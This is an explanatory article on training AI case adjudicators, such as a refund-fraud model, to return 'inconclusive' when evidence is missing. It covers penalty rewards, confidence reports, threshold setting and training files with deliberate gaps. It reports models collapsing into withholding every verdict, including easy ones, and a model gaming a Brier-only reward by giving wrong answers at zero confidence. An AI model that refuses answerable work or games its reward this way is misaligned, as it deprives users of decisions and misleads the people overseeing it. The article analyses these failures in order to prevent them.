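That may be why the gains are small. On a measure that penalizes both guessing and over-hedging, TIAR beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 AbstentionBench question sets. Each result comes from a single training run. After TIAR training, Llama 3.1 8B withheld an answer on 63.8 percent of mathematics problems with missing information, compared with 65.5 percent after training with the plain reward.

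### Ignorance is not the same as an evidence gap

These experiments mostly teach a model to recognize when it doesn't know an answer, rather than when a case file lacks the information needed to decide. The logic puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, and all 656 questions that Pan and colleagues used for training have known answers. Mohamadi and colleagues say their method assumes every question has a verifiable answer. CRAG is closer to casework because the retrieved documents may not contain the answer, but a model can also withhold an answer because it has misread a document that does contain it.

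Mohamadi and colleagues analyzed the reasons models gave for withholding 44 answers to the puzzles. In 59 percent of cases the model cited time or effort, with remarks such as "This is taking too long." In another 23 percent it said the puzzle was too hard. A clerk could not tell from either reason what missing fact to request.

The skill shows little sign of carrying over to missing facts. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B by five methods, two of which used three-way rewards, and tested them on the mathematics problems with missing information. The results depended far more on the model than on the reward. Llama withheld an answer on 61 to 66 percent of the incomplete problems, depending on the method, and Qwen on 93 to 98 percent.

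A developer could still apply the three-way reward to case files by using closed claims. Suppose the shop removes the delivery records from old files and rewards the model according to what those records showed. Suppose also that 70 percent of customers with two earlier refund claims had committed fraud. With penalties of 19 and 3, the model would learn to return inconclusive on these customers' files, which is the right verdict.

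Now suppose that among customers with six earlier claims, 97 percent had committed fraud. An accusation then earns 0.97 − 19 × 0.03 = 0.4 points on average, so the model would learn to accuse all of them, including the 3 percent who never received their order, without any evidence about the parcel in question. The cost rule gives the same result, and a shop that cares only about total losses might accept it. A shop that requires evidence of delivery before it accuses anyone, much as Michigan now requires weekly wage figures, has to label these files inconclusive and give the model the point for that verdict.

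## How penalties can teach a model to withhold everything

The three-way reward makes "inconclusive" the best verdict when the model's confidence is below a chosen threshold, but a trained model doesn't always follow this rule. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can instead produce a model that withholds every answer, including the ones it would get right.

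### How withholding spreads to easy cases

Suppose the shop trains its adjudicator on 100 old files with a penalty of λ = 4.5 for any wrong verdict, so the model should decide when it is more than 82 percent sure. Its verdicts are right 95 percent of the time on the 20 files that contain a delivery record and 60 percent of the time on the 80 that don't. Deciding a file with a record earns 0.95 − 4.5 × 0.05 = 0.725 points on average, while deciding one without a record earns 0.6 − 4.5 × 0.4 = −1.2.

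| Policy | Average points over 100 files |
|---|---|
| Decide every file | −81.5 |
| Withhold every verdict | 0 |
| Decide only the 20 files with a record | 14.5 |

The last policy is best, but withholding everything brings most of the improvement and is easier to learn, because the model doesn't have to tell the two kinds of file apart. The model uses the same parameters for every file, so an update that makes "inconclusive" more likely on a file without a record also makes it more likely on a file with one. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured this effect in two small models that judge whether programs contain bugs. An update computed on correct programs moved the verdict on buggy programs 89 to 99 percent as far as an update computed on buggy programs did. In the shop's case, the 80 hard files contribute a total of 96 points towards withholding, and the 20 easy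 ones contribute only 14.5 against it.

The model could later learn to decide the easy files again, but slowly, because it learns only from the verdicts it gives and by then it gives very few. If a is the chance that it decides a file and m is the average reward for deciding, its expected reward is am. Training changes a by adjusting its log-odds, v = ln(a/(1 − a)), and the derivative of the expected reward with respect to v is a(1 − a)m, which approaches zero as a does.

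Developers usually add a KL term to the reward, which penalizes the model for drifting away from its original version. KL divergence is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One might expect this term to pull a model that has stopped deciding back towards its old behavior. However, Che and colleagues show that for the choice between deciding and withholding, the strength of the pull is a(1 − a)(v₀ − v), where v₀ is the original model's log-odds. It contains the same shrinking factor. If the original model decided 88 percent of files, the two forces on a file with a delivery record are:

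| Chance of deciding | Reward signal | Pull towards the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.065 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.0072 | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.0007 | 0.0089 |

Developers also multiply the KL divergence by a small coefficient, typically between 0.001 and 0.05. Even at 0.05, the KL penalty for withholding everything is only about 11 points over the 100 files, while the model gains about 72 points by avoiding the penalties for wrong verdicts.

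An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its choices, fades in the same way. Reversing the KL divergence would help, because the reversed version grows without limit as the chance of deciding approaches zero, but developers don't normally use it.

Collapse requires three conditions. First, deciding every case must lose points on average, which happens when the model's average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ). Second, the cases must share parameters that limit how differently the model can treat them. If each case had its own parameter, the model would learn the right rule for each one. Third, withholding must be an action that the model chooses during training.

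The problem doesn't show in the average reward. In the shop's example, the average rises from about −0.72 per file towards 0, as it would early in a successful run, but all of the gain comes from the model withholding verdicts.

### A collapse within ten steps

The proofs cover simplified models, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover ordinary language models. So the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short factual questions with a threshold of 82 percent. The model had been right 15 to 35 percent of the time on four-fifths of the training questions and at least 90 percent of the time on the rest. Its first token had to indicate whether it would answer or refuse, so the researchers could read the exact probability of each.

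On 500 easy questions held out from training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. Throughout training, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time when the researchers made it answer.

Three control runs showed that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. They used the same questions and random draws, but the researchers removed that signal and kept the KL term for the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs. At the end of training, the gradient from the reward (the size of the update it produces) was 108 in one control run and zero in the collapsed runs, where the gradient from the KL term had also nearly vanished.

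One run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed by step 10, although it had started out answering only about half of the questions it could answer. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The theory predicts such late recoveries because the model slowly learns to tell easy questions from hard ones. At the end the median was back at 1.0 but the mean was only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many easy questions. The smaller model did not recover within 8,000 steps. A developer who stopped either run after 1,000 steps would have had a model that answered almost nothing.

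The experiments used one family of models, and the researchers chose the mix of questions to meet the conditions for collapse. The model also had to choose before it wrote anything else. An adjudicator that first reasons about the file might separate easy cases from hard ones sooner, but the researchers didn't test that.

### How GRPO can erase the penalty

The training method in these experiments doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation as GRPO does, so that division can't have caused the collapse. But it creates a separate problem once answers are rare.

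Suppose the model judges a file eight times, reaching a verdict once and returning "inconclusive" seven times. If the verdict is right, its reward is 1 and the other seven rewards are 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the verdict's advantage is 2.65. If the verdict is wrong and λ = 4.5, its reward is −4.5, the mean is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so its advantage is −2.65. Raising λ scales the reward and the standard deviation by the same factor, so λ = 19 would also give −2.65. In general, a lone verdict in a group of G answers has an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong.

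The model is therefore trained as though λ were 1, and its threshold for giving a verdict falls from 0.82 to 0.5. At λ = 4.5, a verdict with a 70 percent chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average, but GRPO makes it more likely whenever it is the only verdict in its group. If the model starts to decide such files more often, groups contain several verdicts and the chosen penalty matters again. On files between the two thresholds, these effects can balance when the model decides about one time in G, the group size. The group size then determines how often the model guesses, which the developer meant to control with λ. Che and colleagues confirmed that the penalty's effect can be erased this way, both by exact calculation and by training a small decision component on data from a real model.

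If all eight answers are "inconclusive", every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. When the chance of deciding is 0.1 percent, this happens in 99.2 percent of groups. Some developers discard such groups and keep sampling until they get one with mixed rewards. This makes each training step more effective but takes about 125 times as many samples, so the model learns no faster per sample. Discarding groups doesn't restore the penalty either, because most of the remaining groups contain a single verdict.

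### The critical penalty

A developer can estimate the danger before training. If the model is right with probability p when it answers, answering everything breaks even at a penalty of p/(1 − p). Bottman and Oblomkov tested this critical penalty on grade-school mathematics with another small Qwen model, which was right 70.1 percent of the time. Its critical penalty was therefore 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at four penalties:

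| Penalty | Relative to the critical penalty | Runs | Answers withheld afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | ¼ | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 | 2 | 99% or more |

The untrained model had withheld 2 percent of its answers. At four times the critical penalty, the trained models withheld answers even to problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. These runs didn't divide by the standard deviation either.

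In the run at 1.25 times the critical penalty, the model kept answering because it improved in time. That penalty, 2.9, requires 75 percent accuracy, which the model passed within 40 steps. At four times the critical penalty, it needed 90 percent, but it reached only 80 percent in one run and 77 percent in the other before it stopped answering. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between getting better at the task and giving up on it.

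Mohamadi and colleagues' results on logic puzzles fit this account. Their model's accuracy without a penalty implies a critical penalty of about 5.7, and the model recovered from near-total withholding at λ = 10 but not at λ = 20.

An adjudicator can learn to rule accurately before penalties teach it to withhold every verdict, but only on cases where better reasoning helps. If the delivery record isn't in the file, the model can't work out whether the coat arrived, however much it trains on that file.

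### Collapse at a penalty of 1

The successful experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues both used λ = 1. GRPO's erasure has no effect there because the penalty is already 1. A model that decides everything also needs to be right only half the time to break even. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the untrained model was right on about 53 percent of the questions it answered. If their training questions were no harder, always answering didn't lose points, so the first condition for collapse was not met. Che and colleagues suggest the same explanation for both experiments.

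A penalty of 1 can still teach a model to withhold everything if the model is usually wrong. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this penalty on factual questions without supplying any documents. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38.7 percent of them correctly and Qwen2.5 7B answered 23.0 percent. After training with the three-way reward, Qwen withheld 83 percent of its answers and got only 11.9 percent of the questions right. With small training batches, one model quickly began withholding every answer and stopped learning.

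Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap and trace it to how GRPO compares answers within a group. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong and withheld answers, where withholding scores higher, so the model learns to withhold before it can learn to find the right answer. This is compatible with the shared-parameter explanation, which explains how the habit spreads to questions the model can answer.

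Even lower penalties can teach a model to withhold everything. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to solve mazes and let it walk to an easily reached safe square instead. Solving the maze earned 1 point, the safe square 0.4 and an error 0, which is equivalent to λ = 0.67. Within a few training steps the network always went to the safe square, although every maze had a solution. The same collapse happened at every safe-square reward they tried from 0.3 upwards, while at 0.1 the network almost never went there.

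### Repairs that change the reward

KARL, the method Gao and colleagues propose, makes the reward for withholding depend on whether the model can answer. If at least one answer in the group is right, a right answer earns 1 and both wrong and withheld answers earn −1. If none is right, withholding earns 1 and a wrong answer −1. To let the model improve before it learns caution, the first stage of training uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward on half of the data. The second stage uses the new reward on everything. These are the results for Llama, as percentages of all questions:

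| Training | Right | Withheld | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Three-way reward, λ = 1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL's reward from the start | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| KARL, first stage entirely right-or-wrong | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 |

The last row shows that the first stage must not eliminate withholding, since the second stage can't bring it back. Compared with the three-way reward, the full method raises the share of right answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong ones by 5.2 points. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, so the method would be a poor choice for accusations of fraud.

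KARL also suits open questions better than verdicts. A model that doesn't know a composer's birthplace will rarely guess it, but a model that picks between two verdicts at random will be right half the time. If the model judges a coat file without a delivery record eight times and picks "fraud" or "no fraud" at random in six of them, the chance that none of the six is right is 1 in 64. KARL would therefore nearly always treat the file as answerable and punish "inconclusive".

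Arora and colleagues change the training objective to (1 − c) ln S + c ln(1 − E), where S is the chance of success, E is the chance of error and c sets the degree of caution. The logarithm of S falls more steeply as S approaches zero, so training still pushes the model to answer when it has almost stopped answering. On problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) reduced errors from 79.1 to 8.9 percent and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points.

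The logarithm also makes the cutoff for answering less sharp. On a single case where the model's answer has a chance q of being right, the best policy under this formula is to always answer if q is at least c, and otherwise to answer with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). Setting c = 0.95 would match the shop's threshold for accusations, but the model would still accuse the customer with a 70 percent chance of fraud about one time in six.

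Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward and making it stricter once the model is accurate enough. They tested this on logic problems where one verdict earned a fixed reward without being checked, while the opposite verdict earned a reward only with a valid justification. After a generous first phase, three runs kept giving the verdict that needed justification on at least 67 percent of the cases that called for it. Three runs that used the strict reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent before partly recovering. For an adjudicator, this would mean training at a low λ first. It would help with long or confusing files but would not improve accuracy on files with missing facts.

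### Why an adjudicator is at risk

The shop's penalty for a wrong accusation is 19 points, so the accusations in its training data would have to be right 95 percent of the time to break even. Suppose 60 percent of them concern complete files, where the model is right 97 percent of the time, and 40 percent concern files without a delivery record, where it is right 70 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 86 percent, and the average accusation loses about 1.8 points. To break even, the shop would need complete files for about 93 percent of the accusations, which would leave few incomplete files from which the model could learn to recognize missing records.

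A better model would raise the 97 percent but not the 70 percent. Agencies with many incomplete files are in the same position.

The shop's penalty for a wrong clearance is only 3, so its model might stop accusing anyone but keep clearing customers. This is an extrapolation, because Che and colleagues analyzed a single choice between answering and withholding. If the model did behave this way, overall coverage could stay high while the system returned "inconclusive" even on the customer who signed for her coat.

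### What to log during training

A developer should set aside some complete cases of each kind, including clear frauds and clearly honest claims, and track how the model handles them:

| Quantity to log | Sign of collapse |
|---|---|
| How often the model decides the complete cases, for each correct verdict | A sharp fall in the first steps |
| Accuracy on those cases when it has to decide | Still high while the decision rate falls |
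| Share of groups on those cases in which every answer is "inconclusive" | Approaches 100 percent |
| Gradients from the reward and the KL term, separately | Both approach zero |
| Average reward | Rises to about 0 and stays there |

The decision rate and the forced accuracy are most useful together. If both fall, the model is getting worse at the task. If only the decision rate falls, the model is withholding decisions it could still make. The share of all-inconclusive groups is informative only on complete cases, because a good adjudicator will also return inconclusive every time when a file has a gap.

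The checks have to start early and be frequent. In Che and colleagues' runs the collapse took ten steps, so a developer who tested every 100 steps would have seen it only after it had happened. When the warning signs appear, it is safer to return to an earlier copy of the model and lower the penalty than to wait for a recovery that may take thousands of steps. Che and colleagues recommend removing the choice to withhold from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and the operator applies the threshold afterwards.

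## Training a confidence report and setting the threshold later

To avoid collapse, Che and colleagues have the model give a verdict on every training case, along with a confidence report (its stated probability of being right). After training, the operator sets a confidence threshold and marks any verdict below it as inconclusive.

For the coat with no delivery record, the model might report "fraud, 70 percent". The shop alleges fraud only above 95 percent, so it treats the claim as inconclusive. If reviews become more expensive, the shop can change the threshold without retraining the model.

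The shop should first convert each report into a probability of fraud, because one of its two errors is worse than the other. "No fraud, 60 percent" means a 40 percent chance of fraud. When the courier has nothing more to send and an inconclusive verdict has a loss of 13, the shop should clear any customer whose probability of fraud is below 65 percent, including one the model reports as "fraud, 60 percent".

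### How the Brier score rewards honest confidence

The Brier score penalizes a confidence report c by (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the verdict has a probability q of being right, the average penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when c = q. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70 percent, the average penalty is 0.21 for a report of 70 percent, 0.27 for 95 percent and 0.30 for 100 percent.

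Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Some plausible penalties lack it. For example, if the penalty were the distance between Y and c, the model would do best to report 100 percent whenever it was more than 50 percent sure.

Che and colleagues show why this kind of training doesn't collapse in the same way. The signal that corrects a report is proportional to q − c, so it is strong whenever the report is far off, whereas the signal to resume deciding cases fades once a model has stopped.

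### Why the reward must also pay for right verdicts

Suppose a developer rewards the model only with 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is its reported confidence. A calibrated model that is right 30 percent of the time scores 0.79 on average, while a model that is always wrong and reports 0 percent confidence scores 1.00. A calibrated model that is right less than half the time can therefore raise its score by giving more wrong answers and lowering its confidence to match.

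An adjudicator with two verdicts could exploit this. If it is certain of fraud, it can answer "no fraud, 0 percent" and get full marks. At a 70 percent chance of fraud, "fraud, 70 percent" and "no fraud, 30 percent" both score 0.79. The two reports contain the same information, but the second would mislead a clerk who reads only the verdict.

The remedy is to add a reward for being right:

reward = α·Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

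The weight α sets how much a right verdict is worth. These are the average rewards for a calibrated model:

| How often the model is right | Brier part alone | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With α = 1 or α = 2, a more accurate model always scores higher. Che and colleagues recommend setting α above 1, because at exactly 1 a model that is always wrong and reports 0 percent confidence has no incentive to improve.

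### What confidence training has achieved

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with α = 1, a method they called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They used 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones for a third of the questions, only one for another third and neither for the rest. This makes the questions somewhat like case files with missing documents.

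The table compares RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong training on questions of the same kind and on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | Right, same kind (%) | Calibration error | Right, other sets (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
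| RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was right 63 percent of the time with a calibration error of 37 points, so it must have stated nearly 100 percent confidence in everything. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. When Damani and colleagues instead prompted the right-or-wrong model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, the error fell only from 37 to 34 points.

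On new kinds of questions, RLCR's reports were still off by 21 points. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100 percent. A shop could check for this by asking for the probability of fraud and of no fraud in separate runs and adding the two.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a threshold will be useful. A model that is right 62 percent of the time and reports 62 percent confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but a 95 percent threshold would make every verdict inconclusive. A threshold is useful only if the model tends to report higher confidence in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, RLCR gave the right one higher confidence 69 percent of the time, a modest improvement over the 50 percent expected by chance.

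The Brier score does reward separating files the model is more likely to get right from those it is less likely to get right, but sometimes only slightly. In the shop's 100 training files, the model is right 95 percent of the time on the 20 with a delivery record and 60 percent of the time on the other 80. If it reports 67 percent on every file, its average penalty is 0.22. Reporting 95 percent on the first group and 60 percent on the second lowers the penalty to 0.20.

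Che and colleagues trained confidence reports with α = 2 on the same mix of questions that had made their other models refuse everything. In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47 to about 80 percent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. A single run of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98 percent coverage and 94 percent accuracy.

However, the researchers trained a small linear classifier to read confidence from these models' internal state, and the models never stated it in words. An operator who uses a commercial model through an interface can't access that state and may have only the number the model writes.

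### What a stated confidence measures

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of the confidence a model reports. Kumaran had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Later he showed each model its own answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". He hadn't told the models about this second step when they stated their confidence.

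Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 16 percentage points on the same pairwise measure. Among the four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 51 and 68 percent of the time. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer options did so between 62 and 80 percent of the time.

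Kumaran then removed everything that stated confidence shared with those probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it was generally no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right.

Reasoning models also showed the difference, in 15 of 16 tests. But their answer probabilities weren't clearly better than their stated confidence. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better in four of the seven tests that had both, perhaps because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread across its chain of thought.

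Kumaran tested general-purpose models, not ones trained with RLCR, whose reward ties the confidence report to whether the answer is correct. His result suggests that asking a general-purpose model "are you sure?" after a confident verdict provides little independent evidence that the verdict is right, because the model will probably keep its verdict either way.

### Direct penalties against a threshold

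If confidence reports avoid collapse and leave the threshold adjustable, they might seem better in every way than penalizing wrong verdicts directly. Mohamadi and colleagues found the opposite. They trained an RLCR-style model on the hard MATH problems and compared it with their models trained at separate penalties. The confidence model answered only when its stated confidence reached λ/(1 + λ), the theoretical threshold for each penalty. The last column is the lead of direct penalties in points per 100 problems:

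| λ | Right (%): threshold / direct | Wrong (%): threshold / direct | Withheld (%): threshold / direct | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 / 88.5 | 11.3 / 11.4 | 0.0 / 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3 / 87.6 | 7.4 / 6.3 | 5.3 / 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9 / 85.8 | 5.8 / 6.1 | 13.2 / 8.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9 / 81.8 | 5.8 / 5.2 | 13.3 / 13.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7 / 62.9 | 2.6 / 2.8 | 54.7 / 34.4 | 18.6 |

Mohamadi and colleagues argue that a confidence model has the harder task because it must learn an accurate scale from 0 to 100 percent, while a model trained at one penalty only has to learn which side of one threshold a problem is on. They acknowledge that the two methods would make the same decisions if the confidence were perfectly calibrated and the answers were the same.

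The table also suggests a simpler reason for part of direct training's lead. The model was slightly underconfident, and the theoretical threshold is right only if reported confidence matches accuracy. Raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.91 withheld another 41 percent of the answers. About 92 percent of those were right, so they were worth giving even at λ = 10, where answers need to be right 91 percent of the time. A threshold of 0.83 at λ = 10 would have cut the lead from about 18 points to 12, and a threshold of 0.5 at λ = 2 would have cut it from about 4 points to 1. An operator who tunes the threshold on past cases would therefore lose less than the table suggests, though direct training would still be well ahead at λ = 10.

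The two groups also trained under different conditions. Mohamadi and colleagues' model solved 88.5 percent of the MATH problems when it always answered, so always answering loses points only if λ is above about 7.7. Most of their runs were in no danger of collapse. Che and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the model mostly got wrong. Direct penalties may work better when the model is already accurate, and confidence reports when it isn't. An adjudicator that sees many incomplete files and faces a penalty of 19 for a wrong accusation is closer to Che and colleagues' setup. A proper test would train models with each method on the same case files and tune the threshold on separate ones.

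### Checking confidence after ordinary training

The developer can also train the model only to answer correctly and use a separate tool to measure confidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested this approach against TruthRL, which uses the three-way reward with λ = 1. They set each threshold so that both methods answered the same share of questions, because a model can look more reliable merely by answering fewer.

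They first applied thresholds to the model as it was before TruthRL training. With a crude confidence measure based on the probability of the answer's words, 59 percent of the withheld answers would have been wrong. With a better measure, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, the figure was 85 percent, compared with 84 percent for TruthRL. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing what to withhold, and its remaining advantage came from giving more right answers.

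Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and added a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. At equal coverage, this method's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead is small, but this method also lets the operator change the threshold after training. The classifier needs refitting after the accuracy training, which often weakens the model's own signals of uncertainty.

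Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They left the answering model unchanged and trained an adapted copy to judge its answers. Compared with using the original model's own confidence, this raised average coverage on trivia questions from 20 to 31 percent and lowered the error rate among the answers from 23 to 14.5 percent. Reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain, but the researchers' computing budget limited training to 504 questions.

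### Setting the threshold from past cases

Confidence reports are rarely exact, so an operator should set the threshold by checking verdicts on closed cases with known outcomes. Suppose the shop wants at most 5 percent of its accusations to be wrong. It could pick the lowest threshold that meets this target on the closed cases, but if there are only a few cases, a threshold can meet it by luck.

*Trust or Escalate* (2025) describes a safer procedure, which the paper applies to models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. At each threshold, the operator calculates an upper bound that the true error rate exceeds with only a small probability, such as 5 percent. It starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step, stopping before the first step at which the bound exceeds the target. For the shop, the results might be:

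| Threshold | Past accusations above it | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 0 | 0% | 3.7% |
| 0.97 | 160 | 3 | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.95 | 220 | 7 | 3.2% | 5.9% |

The shop should choose 0.97. At 0.95 the observed error is also below 5 percent, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 5 percent. Even with no errors, the shop would need at least 59 past accusations to meet this standard.

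The extra caution matters in practice. *Trust or Escalate* reports 1,000 trials with a target of 90 percent agreement with people. GPT-4 with a threshold chosen from the observed error alone met the target in only 47.5 percent of trials. A sequence of three models with thresholds set by the upper bound met it in 90.8 percent, at nearly the same coverage.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have a model first judge from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and judges again, and it abstains only if its confidence is still too low. They set both confidence thresholds using past cases. An adjudicator could likewise request the courier's record automatically before returning inconclusive.

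With a target error rate of 20 percent, the search raised one model's coverage from 7 to 82 percent on one set of questions. However, it made the model less certain in 14 to 29 percent of cases. With a 5 percent target, coverage still never exceeded 21 percent and was often close to zero, so a shop that demands reliable accusations may get very few.

Badshah and colleagues also try many pairs of thresholds and keep the one with the highest coverage, which makes it more likely that the chosen pair did well by luck. Their basic guarantee strictly applies only to a pair fixed in advance, so they offer a more conservative version that corrects for the search.

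### When the guarantee fails

These guarantees assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Badshah and colleagues tested this by repeating their web searches three months later. More than half of the top results had changed, but the error rates stayed below their targets, probably because the new pages were about as informative as the old ones.

A change in the questions can do more harm. Terven and colleagues set up their selector on a collection of trivia questions, then used it unchanged on questions made from real search queries, where it scored worse than a system that never answers. The shop might face a similar change when it switches couriers or when fraudsters learn which claims it pays. The shop should keep checking a random sample of decided cases and reset the threshold when the error rate rises.

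The guarantee is also only as good as the recorded outcomes. *Trust or Escalate* guarantees agreement with the majority of human raters, who can be wrong. Michigan's unappealed fraud findings would have been a much worse guide to the correct outcome.

Even with accurate records, the guarantee applies to accusations on average, not to each kind of accusation. Suppose the shop makes 200 accusations and 8 are wrong, for an error rate of 4 percent. If 180 of the files had a delivery record and 20 didn't, each group could contain 4 of the errors, for error rates of about 2 percent with a record and 20 percent without one. The shop could set a separate threshold for files without a record, but it would need enough closed cases of that kind.

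### Confidence is not sufficiency

Suppose 96 percent of people who quit their jobs in some region turn out to be ineligible for unemployment benefits. One claimant's file contains only her name and the fact that she quit, and the model reports "ineligible, 96 percent". Its confidence is correct, but nobody has asked why she quit. If she quit because her employer had stopped paying her, asking would have shown that she is eligible.

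Another claimant's file contains every fact the law requires, but his pay cut is a borderline case, and the model reports "eligible, 60 percent". With a threshold of 95 percent, the system returns inconclusive on this complete file but denies the first claim, whose file is almost empty.

Better confidence training wouldn't fix this. The report on the first claimant is already accurate, with an average Brier penalty of 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the second. A guarantee of at most 5 percent errors wouldn't help either, because the error rate on claims like hers is 4 percent. RLCR's training questions with missing paragraphs don't teach the distinction. The reward depends on whether the model's answer matches the original one, so the model learns how often it can guess right without the paragraph.

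Deciding from base rates is sometimes reasonable, as with the refund for the €8 scarf, which harms no customer. A verdict that harms the person judged, such as a denial or an accusation, needs facts about that person's own case. An operator can require this by having the system report separately whether the file contains every required fact, for example with a requirement checklist. For such verdicts, the two reports lead to different next steps:

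| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every required fact is in the file | Decide | Send to a stronger model or a clerk |
| A required fact is missing | Return inconclusive and request the fact | Return inconclusive and request the fact |

The outcomes of closed claims can train the confidence report but not the report on missing facts, because an outcome doesn't show whether the file was complete when the model judged it. Even if the woman who quit turns out to be ineligible, her file was still almost empty at that point.

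## Building training cases with known evidence gaps

To train a model to report missing facts, a developer can create case files with known gaps. The simplest way is to take a complete case, delete one decisive fact and keep both versions as a matched pair. The correct verdict on the incomplete version is inconclusive, whatever the deleted fact showed.

### One claim in three versions

A model trained only on such pairs could learn that short files are inconclusive. To prevent this, the developer adds a third version that lacks an irrelevant fact of about the same length:

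| Record | Complete file | Decisive fact missing | Irrelevant fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and payment for a €180 coat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's message that the parcel never came | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two earlier refund claims | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scan as the parcel left the depot on 4 March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Courier's record of the identity check and signature | Yes | **No** | Yes |
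| Warehouse record of the box's size and weight | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Correct verdict | Fraud | Inconclusive | Fraud |
| Gap to name | None | What happened after the depot | None |

The shop also needs complete files in which the driver brought the coat back. Otherwise the model could learn that any delivery record means fraud.

Leaving out the third version can lead a model to abstain on cases it could answer. *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (2026) describes models trained to abstain when a spectrum, a set of light measurements, lacked the part they needed. In three training runs, accuracy fell by 54 to 70 points when only irrelevant measurements were missing, because the models had learned to abstain on any shortened input. This did not happen in any of the six runs that included shortened but answerable spectra.

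File length can also make a poor model look good. In *Compression-Aware Abstention*, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026) studied software that saves memory by discarding part of the text a model has read. They trained a model to answer if the decisive words survived and to abstain if they didn't. Heavy compression usually removed those words, so a rule that looked only at how much text was left got 93 percent of the test cases right, compared with 86 percent for the trained model. When half the text survived, and answering and abstaining were each correct in about half the cases, the rule got 54 percent right and the model 69 percent.

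### Deleting a fact without leaving a clue

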